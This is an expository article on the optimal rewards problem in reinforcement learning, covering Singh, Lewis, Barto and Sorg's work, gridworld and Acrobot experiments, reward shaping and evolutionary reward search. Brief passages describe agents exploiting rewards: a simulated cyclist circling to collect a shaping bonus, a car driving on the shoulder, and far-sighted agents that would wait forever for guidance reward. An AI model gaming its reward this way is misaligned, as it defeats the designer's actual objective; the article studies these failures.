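# The optimal rewards problem: learning the reward that makes a limited agent serve its designer's objective

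## Two reward functions for one agent

The optimal rewards problem is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer has an objective and an agent that will pursue whatever reward function the designer gives it. The problem is to find the reward function that leads this agent to do best on the objective. A perfect agent could be given the objective as its reward, but real agents have limited time, memory or knowledge, and a different reward can help them do better on the objective.

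Singh, Lewis and Barto posed the problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) while asking why animals find some things rewarding and not others. Sorg restated it for an engineer building one artificial agent in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A reward function assigns these numbers to states, or to states and actions together. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's aim as maximizing its expected *return*, the sum of future rewards. Usually the sum is discounted, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by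 γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A good early move in backgammon, for example, may be rewarded only when the game ends. Many agents therefore learn a *value function*, which predicts the return that will follow from each state, and choose actions that lead to states of higher value. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a prediction Q(s, a) of the return for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves this estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The agent also acts at random with some small probability ε, so that it keeps exploring.

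### Scoring and steering

In the standard set-up, as Sorg points out, one reward function serves two purposes. It ranks behaviours, so the designer can decide which of two agents did better, and the agent uses it to decide what to do. The designer can instead use a different function for each purpose. For example, the designer of a chess program wants it to win, but the program receives a reward for winning only once a game and has difficulty learning from it. Adding a reward for taking the opposing queen may help, even though the designer doesn't value capturing queens for its own sake.

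The *objective reward* expresses what the designer wants and is used to score the agent's behaviour. The *guidance reward* is the one the agent tries to maximise. Papers that take an evolutionary view call the objective reward "fitness", and many papers call the guidance reward "internal" or "intrinsic".

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Sorg with the distinction and compare the steering kind of reward to a trail of bread crumbs. Their own work is about expressing a task. A designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward that depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), and they prove that for some tasks no such reward exists. The optimal rewards problem can avoid this limit because its definition lets the designer score the whole course of events in any way.

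### The formal problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a journal article that followed a year after the first paper, give the definition in its general form:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle} \, [F(h)]$$

The agent A is a particular learning or planning algorithm with all its settings fixed except the reward. A(r) is that agent using guidance reward r, and the reward space $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of guidance rewards under consideration. E is an environment drawn from P, a probability distribution over the environments the agent may face. Running A(r) in E for the agent's lifetime produces a history h, the full sequence of its observations and actions, and F gives that history a single score. Both the environment and the agent may involve chance, so the definition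 averages the score over environments and over the histories that can arise in each. The optimal guidance reward r* is the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ with the highest average score.

Because the guidance reward is not part of F, it can affect the score only by changing what the agent does. An agent that collects a lot of guidance reward may still score nothing. The two quantities may also add up differently over time. The agents in this article discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the score counts the food they have eaten without discounting.

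The definition also contains two nested searches. During its lifetime, the agent searches for a good policy under the r it has, while the designer (or evolution) searches for a good r in an outer loop. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to exploit whatever stays the same across environments, including the agent's own quirks, and the agent to learn the particulars of the environment it lands in. Sorg writes the problem for a single environment without losing generality, because a distribution over environments is equivalent to one environment that begins by randomly drawing one of them.

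Let J(r) be the agent's expected score under guidance reward r, and let r_O be the objective reward. The optimal guidance reward r* maximizes J over $\mathcal{R}$, so if $\mathcal{R}$ contains r_O, then J(r*) ≥ J(r_O). The optimal guidance reward therefore never does worse in expectation than the objective reward, however the agent learns or plans.

The inequality concerns the best member of the reward space and gives no method for finding it. Singh and colleagues call finding the true optimum "usually intractable" and settle for good rewards from a coarse search. Any practical search also has to estimate J from a finite number of simulated lifetimes, so a reward that beats the objective reward in the sample may actually be worse. The inequality holds on average over P, so r* may still do worse than r_O in some environments. It also doesn't account for the computation the search requires,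 and it is guaranteed only if the designer includes r_O in the reward space.

### The answer depends on the agent

Since the formula includes the agent A, the solution depends on both the agent and the task. Sorg shows how much it can vary in a small simulated world called Fish-or-Bait. The world is a grid of 36 squares with worms in one corner, fish in another, and barriers the agent must walk around. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1.0. Worms are easy to get, because the agent only has to find their corner and stay there eating. To get a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it on the way. It must then go back for another worm to get the next fish.

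The agent was a Q-learner, and Sorg varied its lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For each lifetime he searched over guidance rewards made of three numbers, one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for all other times. To make the comparison fair, he added the best constant offset to the objective reward, which leaves its ranking of histories unchanged but can make a Q-learner explore more at the start.

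The optimal guidance reward did better at every lifetime, though only slightly for short ones. Agents using it switched from worms to fish once their lifetimes reached 26,000 steps, while agents using the objective reward did not benefit from switching until about 40,000. With lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. In that range, the best guidance reward strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps, it rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

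The lifetime at which fishing became worthwhile also depended on the agent. When Sorg raised ε, the rate of random actions, the agent had more trouble carrying a worm across the grid without eating it, and fishing became worthwhile only at longer lifetimes. This experiment used a lookup-table learner on a tiny grid, so it is weak evidence about how much a designer would gain elsewhere. But it does show that a good guidance reward can disagree with the objective about which outcomes are better.

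### Three neighbouring problems

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a demonstrator's behaviour which reward function the demonstrator was optimising. Preference elicitation, a related line of work, looks for efficient ways to learn a designer's wishes from the designer. Both address the difficulty of stating an objective completely. For example, someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find that it drives on the shoulder, because nobody thought to forbid that. Sorg sets this difficulty aside. In the optimal rewards problem, the designer knows the objective and must find the reward function to give the agent. If the objective is badly chosen, a perfect solution still produces an agent that pursues it effectively.

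Reward shaping is closer. A shaping reward is an extra reward that speeds up learning by marking progress, and a careless one can backfire. In a 1998 experiment that Sorg recounts, Randløv and Alstrøm paid a simulated cyclist a small bonus for riding towards its goal. Unless they also charged it for riding away, it went round in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of extra reward that avoids such trouble. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and for a move from state s to state s′ add

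$$F_\Phi(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

(F is the customary letter here too, but it is unrelated to the score F(h).) Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return and the next adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so each positive term cancels with the negative term that follows it. Over an endless path, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This extra return depends only on where the agent started, so every policy shifts by the same amount and the optimal ones stay optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other additive term can make a suboptimal policy look best.

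Potential-based shaping thus preserves the optimal policy, but this helps little if the agent will never reach that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are set according to the potential. The effect of shaping therefore fades as the agent learns, whereas Singh and colleagues argue that some limited agents need a lasting change in behaviour. A potential-based reward may solve a particular optimal rewards problem, but the definition doesn't favour that form, and the reward that penalised eating fish in Fish-or-Bait changed which behaviour was optimal.

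Researchers had also been designing curiosity bonuses by hand for two decades. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber rewarded agents for reducing the errors in their model of the world. In 1990, Sutton gave a bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently, because his agent modelled the world as fixed when it was actually changing. Other bonuses favour states that the agent has seldom visited, and some come with proofs that the agent will learn efficiently. Sorg treats all of these as candidate solutions, but in his view they lacked a clear separation between the agent's goals and the designer's, and hence a common standard for comparing them. The optimal rewards problem provides that standard. A designer can include a curiosity bonus as one feature in the reward space and let the search set its weight, which may be zero.

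Standard textbook advice is that the reward should convey *what* the agent is to achieve and never *how*, which rules out all such additions. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for someone inventing hints by intuition, but they disagree with the stronger reading, that prior knowledge has no place in a reward at all. They found rewards that carry useful knowledge, though only through extensive search.

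### Why animals enjoy eating

The problem grew out of a puzzle in psychology. In evolutionary terms, an animal succeeds by leaving descendants, yet animals enjoy food, sex and play, and will work for the chance to explore. In 1950 Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours with no other reward. Psychologists call this *intrinsic* motivation, doing something for its own sake, as opposed to *extrinsic* motivation, doing it for a separate reward. Hull's influential theory derived all motives from bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learned association. Curiosity doesn't fit this theory, because infants explore almost from birth, before they could have learned such an association, and the urge persists without the repeated pairing with food or comfort that a learned reward needs to last.

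Singh and colleagues proposed in 2009 that evolution had solved an optimal rewards problem in which F is reproductive success. A reward that mirrored F might be one at the birth of a child and zero otherwise, and a creature could learn almost nothing from it about how to stay alive until then. It can learn from rewards for more immediate things. In their 2009 and 2010 simulations, only eating counted towards fitness, but the best rewards they found also penalised thirst in one world and encouraged the agent to open boxes in another.

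They concluded from this that intrinsic and extrinsic reward differ only in degree, according to the length of the causal chain from the rewarded activity to reproductive success. Sex is a few steps from reproductive success and childhood play is many steps away, but both only predict it. Whether a reward comes from inside or outside the animal can't separate the two kinds because, as Barto stresses, every reward signal arises inside the organism. The simulations show that a single search can produce both kinds of reward, but they aren't evidence about how any actual species acquired its preferences. The claim rests more on the argument than on the gridworld simulations.

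Two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, had already reached a similar conclusion in *Information, evolution and utility* (2006) by asking why people have utility for anything except descendants. In their small model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Accepting leads to success with probability p, rejecting with probability q, and the agent sees only noisy signals of each. It uses one fixed rule to turn signals into estimates, whatever the signals are about. The agent values success at 1 and the act of accepting at y, so it accepts whenever y plus its estimate of p − q is above zero. Evolution selects the y that makes success most frequent.

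If the agent read its signals correctly, the best y would be zero, meaning no taste for food as such. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly, while q is always 1/3 and the signal about q is pure noise, spread evenly over the same range. An agent that takes both signals at face value then rejects too often. The best y is 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

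The size of the correction depends on the cases where the agent is nearly undecided, because a small change in y can alter the choice only in those cases. An agent that overrates an option on average may still need a correction in its favour if it underrates the option in the close cases. The evolved liking for an activity is therefore a poor guide to the activity's value, because it reflects the value the agent fails to see for itself in close cases.

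Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusts an agent's tastes, rather than just improving its beliefs, because tastes are much easier to adjust. Some individuals like carrots a little more than others, and selection favours those whose choices work out, however complicated the nutrition behind it. Building a brain that knows about vitamin A would take trial and error in a vastly larger space. A better rule for reading signals would not remove the need to adjust tastes either, as long as one rule has to serve for everything. In their example, some rules make the best y zero for a particular value of q, but any one rule does this for only a single value. An animal that meets many kinds of situation will therefore still need its tastes to compensate.

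## Agent limits that a different reward can offset

An artificial agent can also need a reward that compensates for what it fails to see. The simplest case is small enough to work out by hand.

### A line with food at one end

Four positions, numbered 0 to 3, lie in a line with food at position 3. At each step, the agent can go left, stay or go right. Going left from 0 leaves it at 0. Reaching the food earns an objective reward of 1 and returns the agent to 0 at once.

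The agent knows all this, but before each action it considers only a fixed number of future steps, its *planning depth*. It adds up the reward along every course of action of that length, with just enough discounting to prefer eating sooner, and takes the first step of the best one, breaking ties at random.

At planning depth 1, an agent at position 2 sees that going right earns 1, and goes right. From 0 and 1 every action looks worthless, so it moves at random. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the average number of steps to the next meal from each position. Then E₂ = 1, and

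$$E_0 = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}E_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}E_1, \qquad E_1 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}E_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}E_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}E_2$$

because two of the three actions at 0 leave the agent where it is, while the three actions at 1 lead to 0, 1 and 2. The first equation simplifies to E₀ = E₁ + 3 and the second to 2E₁ = E₀ + 4, so E₁ = 7 and E₀ = 10. The agent needs ten steps per meal.

At depth 2, the agent can see the food from position 1, so E₁ = 2. It moves at random only at position 0, so E₀ = 2 + 3 = 5. At depth 3, it can see the food from every position and eats every three steps, which is the best possible.

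Suppose the designer gives the depth-1 agent a guidance reward of 0.4 for being at position 1 after a step, 0.8 for being at position 2, and 1 for food. At 0, going right earns 0.4 and the other actions earn nothing. At 1, going right earns 0.8 and staying earns 0.4. At 2, eating earns 1 and staying earns 0.8. The agent therefore goes right until it reaches position 2 and then eats, getting food every three steps. The new reward makes up for two missing levels of planning, though the designer still cares only about food. These values suit this particular agent. One that looked further ahead would earn more guidance reward by waiting at position 2, so it would never eat.

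### Six kinds of agent

A designer who can change the reward can usually change other things about the agent too. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, keep the two apart by writing an agent as G(r, θ). Here r is the guidance reward and θ is everything else in the design, such as the learning rate or the planning depth. The designer can afford to run only some designs, and these form a bounded set Θ. The unbounded set contains every possible rule for turning a history of observations and actions into the next action. Two ways of choosing the reward and three ways of choosing the design give six agents:

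| | Fixed design | Best design in the bounded set | Best design in the unbounded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective reward** | A | B | C |
| **Optimised guidance reward** | D | E | F |

Agent A is the usual reinforcement learning agent, with settings the designer picked from experience or a partial search. Agent E has the best combination of reward and feasible design, so it is the best agent a designer with limited resources could hope to build. The objective reward measures the performance of all six agents.

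Moving right or down in the table adds options to the search without removing any, so the expected score can't fall. This gives A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. The order is only partial. It doesn't determine whether B scores higher than D, so a designer starting from A can't use it to decide whether to work on the agent or on the reward.

The paper's main conjecture is that E is strictly better than B in many environments and for many bounded sets of designs. This would mean that a different reward often recovers part of the performance the designer loses by having to build a bounded agent. A second conjecture is that this benefit vanishes for unbounded agents. The paper words it as "no performance difference between E and F", but that can't be right in general. If the only agent the designer can build has planning depth 0, it acts at random under any reward, and E is far worse than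 F. The paper's reasoning is that an unbounded agent can already maximise the objective reward perfectly. That reasoning applies instead to C and F, and Sorg states the result for that pair in his dissertation. It follows from the definitions, because C is already the best of all possible rules for acting and no reward can produce a better one.

Finding the best design in a rich set is intractable, so the paper's five experiments compare A with an approximation of D. They test whether a new reward improves an agent whose design is fixed. This test is the same as comparing B with E only if the bounded set contains a single design.

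### Planning depth and hidden food

The first experiment has the same difficulty as the line. A bird lives on a grid of nine squares, divided by walls into three corridors that connect only at the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms per step as possible in the long run. The bird sees where the worm is, learns a model of its world by counting the results of its actions, and uses the model to plan to a fixed depth.

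From the worst starting point, the bird needs a planning depth of 8 to see any reward. At lower depths it often has nothing to choose between and wanders. Random wandering is an inefficient way to get within range of a worm, so Sorg and colleagues added a feature that rewards the bird for doing things it has not done for a while:

$$\phi_c(s, a) = 1 - \frac{1}{c(s, a)}$$

Here c(s, a) is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. This *inverse-recency feature* is 0 for an action the agent last took in that state one step ago, 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, and close to 1 for one it last took long ago. The guidance reward is β_E φ_E + β_c φ_c, where φ_E is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The search chooses the weights β_E and β_c. With β_E = 1 and β_c = 0, the guidance reward is the objective reward.

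Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested them in 200 trials of 200,000 steps. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. At depth 8 and above, the objective reward already leads to optimal behaviour. In between, the best guidance reward gave a large improvement, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two extra levels of planning. They expect this pattern to hold for other limits, with the greatest benefit at some intermediate level, where the agent is capable enough to use a better reward but not so capable that the objective reward is enough.

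In the second experiment, the bird can't see the worm unless it is on the same square. Planning depth is now unlimited, but the bird lacks memory. It treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it can't take into account which corridor ends it has just found empty. Its model has learned that worms turn up at these places, so it keeps predicting that one might be there. Singh and colleagues, describing the same task, write that the model "hallucinates" food. With the objective reward, the bird tends to get stuck checking the same place.

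When rewarded only for eating, the bird with the wrong model ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. A bird acting at random ate 0.0060 per step, about 700 times as many. With the best guidance reward, the bird ate 0.0745 per step, or one worm every 13 steps, although its model was just as wrong. This reward gave the inverse-recency feature a weight of 0.989, against 0.147 for eating. The inverse-recency weight had to be this large to outweigh the food that the model wrongly predicted nearby. With this reward, the bird toured the corridors systematically. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be did better still, eating 0.1153 worms per step.

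Singh and colleagues report that over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, the bird ate an average of 408.7 worms with the same two weights, 1.1 with the objective reward and 60.5 when acting at random. The best reward's advantage is smaller here, but its rate of about 0.041 worms per step is still nearly seven times the random rate.

The worm keeps moving, so an agent without a memory of its search has to keep exploring for its whole life. Most exploration bonuses would not work here, because they are meant to help an agent settle on a good policy quickly and so fade as it gains experience.

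### Models that are wrong in places

In the next two experiments, the agent's model is good in most of the world and bad in one part of it. In the Dark Room environment, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. The shortest path between them goes through a two-square dark room, where the agent can't tell which square it is on. Its moves also fail one time in ten and send it in a random direction.

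The agent plans without a depth limit, but its model assumes that its next location depends only on its last observed location and its action. In the dark room, the next location also depends on how the agent came in. With the objective reward, the agent repeatedly goes into the room and comes out on the side it entered from, because its model gives some chance of emerging on the other side.

Sorg and colleagues gave the search a feature that measures how wrong the model has recently been about a particular step. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent keeps a running average μ of its prediction errors:

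$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + 0.1\,(\delta - \mu)$$

δ is 1 minus the probability the model gave an outcome if that outcome occurs, and the negative of that probability if another outcome occurs. The feature is the average of μ² over the model's predictions of the agent's location, the food's location and hunger.

This lets the agent distinguish chance errors from errors caused by a poor model. Suppose an action has a particular result nine times in ten and the model correctly gives it a probability of 0.9. The error is +0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. In the dark room, the true probability depends on which half the agent is in, so the errors can be mostly positive or mostly negative for a while, which moves μ away from zero.

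The reward space also includes a novelty bonus, because an agent that only avoided what it couldn't predict would never explore, since at first it can predict nothing. The bonus shrinks roughly as 1/(n + 1), where n is how often the agent has tried the action in similar circumstances. The best reward found gives a positive weight to eating, a large negative weight to model error and a small positive weight to novelty. With this reward, the agent explores the dark room, finds that its predictions fail there, and afterwards walks around it.

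The Windy environment replaces the dark room with a giant fan, which always blows away from the worm. On the fan's square, a move fails 95 per cent of the time and the wind pushes the agent back. The agent's model assumes that its movements don't depend on where the worm is, so it can't learn that the wind will always be against it. With the objective reward, it tries to push past the fan when it would be quicker to go around. The researchers also tried each world's best reward in the other world, along with a single set of rounded weights in both. The last two columns give worms eaten per step:

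| Guidance reward | Eating | Model error | Novelty | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
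| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

All three guidance rewards come close to the best an agent can do by going around. In the Dark Room this is not the true optimum, because an agent that kept track of its position would probably walk through. The rewards transfer well because they depend on the agent's own prediction errors and on nothing specific to a room or a fan. But both worlds use the same agent and almost the same task, and Sorg and colleagues call the result "small and preliminary".

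### Swinging up a robot arm

The researchers had built all of those worlds themselves, so for the fifth experiment they used a standard test problem called Acrobot. A simulated two-link arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the tip to one arm's length above the fixed joint. The objective reward is −1 per step, and the score covers the first 50 attempts, so learning quickly matters.

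The agent is a Q-learner. The arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent can't keep a separate estimate for every state. Instead, it divides each quantity into k bins and shares what it learns among similar states. More bins allow finer distinctions, but what the agent learns from each experience then applies to fewer states, and the best k isn't obvious in advance. The guidance reward could combine a constant with the height h of the tip, which ranges from −1 to 1. The goal is at h = 0.5.

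The best reward was roughly h − 0.1 at every resolution. It improved the score for every k except 2, the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude for it to use the height. This resembles the lower end of the pattern in the first experiment. For many starting values of k, changing the reward helped more than changing k.

As in the line example, this reward suits a learner with limited ability. An agent that could hold the tip at a height between 0.1 and 0.5 would earn a positive reward at every step and have no reason to finish. But the Q-learner, which had only 50 attempts to learn from, finished sooner with this reward than with the objective reward.

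### What shaping can and cannot repair

Potential-based shaping can be a safer way to offset limited planning depth, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the line example, let the potential be 0, 0.4 and 0.8 at positions 0, 1 and 2. With very little discounting, each step to the right adds 0.4 and staying adds almost nothing. Eating gives a reward of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because it returns the agent to position 0. A depth-1 agent still goes right from every position, and a far-sighted agent no longer has a reason to wait at position 2.

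In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis show why this works in general. When a plan stops after H steps, the shaping terms cancel except for the starting term and an end term, γ^H Φ(s_H), so shaping adds an estimate of the value of the state where the plan stops. If Φ is the true value of acting optimally from that state, it fully corrects for the missing steps, and no other reward can do better for an agent whose only limitation is a short planning depth. Designers rarely know that value and have to estimate it.

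Shaping can't help the agents in the second, third and fourth experiments, because they already plan without a depth limit and their problem is a wrong model. The cancellation that Ng and colleagues proved holds in any environment, including the one that the agent's model describes. Each agent follows a policy that is optimal in its model, and shaping leaves that policy optimal. Except by breaking ties, no potential based on the agent's observations can stop the bird from rechecking the same empty corridor.

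A potential that depended on the bird's history could do more, but this would amount to giving the bird a memory. *Rewarding DINO*, a 2026 paper on predicting rewards for robot tasks from camera images, notes a related difficulty: an image may not show everything relevant to the task, in which case the shaping guarantee fails. The guarantee can return if the reward model has a memory or works with beliefs about the hidden state. In the hidden-food world, the original problem is the lack of such a memory.

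Other work adapts the reward to the agent but keeps the optimal policy as the target. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) considers a teacher who knows the optimal policy and chooses rewards based on the learner's current behaviour, so that the learner reaches optimal behaviour sooner. This aim makes sense if the learner can eventually behave optimally. The Dark Room agent never learns to find its way through the room, so it does better with a reward that makes the detour its best option.

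### Improving the agent instead

A designer could fix an agent's fault instead of changing its reward. In the hidden-food world, fixing the fault is clearly better. The bird only needs to remember which of three corridor ends it has checked since its last meal, at most eight combinations, and an agent that does something like this outperforms the agent with the best guidance reward by half.

The inverse-recency feature also needs its own memory to record when the agent last took each action in each state. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information the reward adds, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of changing the goal.

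The comparison could change in a larger world. With 30 places to search, there are over a billion combinations of checked and unchecked places, which makes planning with all of them much harder. The record needed for the inverse-recency feature grows only in proportion to the number of states and actions. This is a reason to expect rewards to be useful where a full repair would take too much computation, but the 2010 experiments are too small to test it.

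Fixing only some of an agent's limits can also make it do worse. With hidden food and the objective reward, a bird that doesn't plan eats about 700 times as much as one that plans without limit, because better planning makes the bird follow its mistaken model more faithfully. In a later version of the task, Sorg also found that agents with the objective reward did worse when they planned more than one step ahead.

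In his dissertation, Sorg also considers a broader version of the objection. A designer could search over every program the available computer can run, including programs that don't maximise any reward, and the best of these must be at least as good as the best reward-driven agent. Sorg replies that limiting the search to reward-driven agents loses nothing if the reward can be flexible enough. For any policy π, a reward of 0 for the action π would take and −1 for every other action makes a planning agent follow π, whatever its model predicts. A designer can therefore use a reward to dictate every action, set a bare goal, or do something in between. Near the goal-setting end, the agent still works out its behaviour from its own model, so the same reward can produce suitable behaviour in a new environment, as in the swap between Dark Room and Windy.

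But it also follows from this argument that a reward can hide the computation a better agent would need. If the reward dictates every action, whatever computes the reward is doing the agent's work. Sorg acknowledges that all the computation could move into the reward function, and that his experiments do not account for the resources used to find the reward or compute it.

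## Exhaustive and evolutionary search for rewards

The most direct way to find a reward that makes up for an agent's limits is to treat the agent as a black box. The designer gives the agent a reward, runs it for a whole lifetime, scores its behavior against the objective, and uses the scores to decide which rewards to try next. The search needs no knowledge of how the agent learns or plans, so the same program can work with a Q-learner, a planner with a wrong model, or a neural network.

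```
candidates ← K rewards from the reward space
repeat for G rounds:
    for each reward r among the candidates:
        repeat N times:
            draw an environment E from P
            start a fresh agent that uses r
            run it in E for a whole lifetime of T steps
            score the history with F
        J(r) ← average of the N scores
    survivors ← the candidates with the highest J
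    candidates ← survivors, plus varied copies of them
return the reward with the highest J
```

An exhaustive search evaluates every candidate reward on a grid in a single round. An evolutionary search starts with fewer candidates and runs for many rounds. It makes new candidates by *mutation*, which randomly changes one surviving reward, or by *crossover*, which combines parts of two.

The search simulates G × K × N × T steps in all. Trying M different learning rates or other settings for each reward multiplies this by M. The lifetimes within a round are independent, so many computers can run them at once, but the total computation stays the same.

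N can't be very small, because luck affects the score in every lifetime. In the hidden-food world, the bird's score under the best reward had a standard deviation of 13.7 worms across lifetimes. An average over 200 lifetimes is therefore uncertain by about 1 worm, and an average over 10 by more than 4.

The designer can sometimes shrink the reward space without losing anything. For that bird, Singh and colleagues only had to search over the ratio and signs of the two weights, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change what a planner does. They tried pairs of weights whose squares sum to 1, sampling more finely where needed, and tested (0, 0) separately.

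### Early evolutionary searches

The idea of evolving what an agent finds rewarding is older than the optimal rewards problem. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether an organism could learn if natural selection were its only feedback. Each simulated organism had two neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the organism sensed and produced a number for how good its situation was, and the genes fixed this network's weights for life. The action network chose what to do, and the genes set only its starting weights. The organism became more likely to repeat an action in similar circumstances if the evaluation rose afterward, and less likely if it fell.

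In Ackley and Littman's simulation, populations that both learned and evolved were better at surviving to the end than those that did only one. But Singh and colleagues point out that the evolved reward was *secondary*, the kind an animal normally acquires by learning what predicts food or comfort. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns these predictions through its value function, so evolution had to provide evaluations that a Q-learner could have learned.

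Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, applied evolution to the designer's version of the problem, evolving a potential-based shaping reward together with three of the learner's settings: its learning rate, its discount factor and a "temperature" that controls how randomly it acts. They tested this on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and then transferred rewards and settings evolved in simulation to a real foraging robot. In his doctoral thesis, *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, Elfwing (2007) argues for evolving rewards and settings together because they may influence one another. For example, a shaping reward that works with one learning rate may be useless with another.

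*Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) classifies this work as Darwinian because learning starts from scratch in every generation. An agent's experience affects only whether its reward survives. The method takes a lot of computation because each new candidate has to learn the whole task again.

Elfwing and colleagues searched only among potential-based rewards, so they could not have found the rewards that helped the Fish-or-Bait agent or the bird with the wrong model.

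### The boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues removed this restriction and searched by brute force. Their world is a grid of 36 squares, and barriers with gaps divide it into four rooms. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's lifetime, so there are six possible worlds.

A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and the food escapes once it is fully open. To eat, the agent has to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time, and its score is the number of meals in its lifetime.

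The agent is a Q-learner with a lookup table. It observes its location, its hunger, the state of both boxes and whether there is food on its square. The guidance reward can depend only on hunger and the boxes, which gives seven possible situations, each assigned one number. Ten values for each number would give ten million possible rewards. Singh and colleagues instead used their experience with this world to pick a coarser grid of 54,000.

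For each reward, they tried a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result. They tuned the objective-based rewards in the same way, and these could have any two values, one for satiated states and one for hungry states. In terms of the six kinds of agent, this compares B with E over a small set of designs, a comparison that the five experiments of Sorg and colleagues did not make.

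The experiment had two conditions. In the *constant* condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the *step* condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. With 200 sampled worlds per reward, the step condition takes 216 billion simulated steps for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate.

The best reward beat the best objective-based reward in both conditions. The table gives the values:

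| Agent and boxes | Constant: best reward | Constant: best objective-based | Step: best reward | Step: best objective-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
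| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half-open only just after the agent has opened it, so the two half-open rows show how much the reward favours opening boxes. In the constant condition, the agent gets a clear bonus for opening one. In the step condition, it gets −0.01, compared with −0.05 in every other hungry situation, so opening a box is the only way to reduce the penalty until there is food.

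This helps even when the boxes are empty, because the agent would otherwise learn no preference for opening them. Under the objective-based reward, it gets −0.01 at each of the first 10,000 steps, whatever it does. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of an endless series of these rewards is −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so all its Q-values fall from about 0 towards −1. While they are falling, the actions it has tried least look best, so it explores. But it ends up with no reason to prefer one action to another, and when food arrives it has to learn from scratch that opening boxes is worthwhile.

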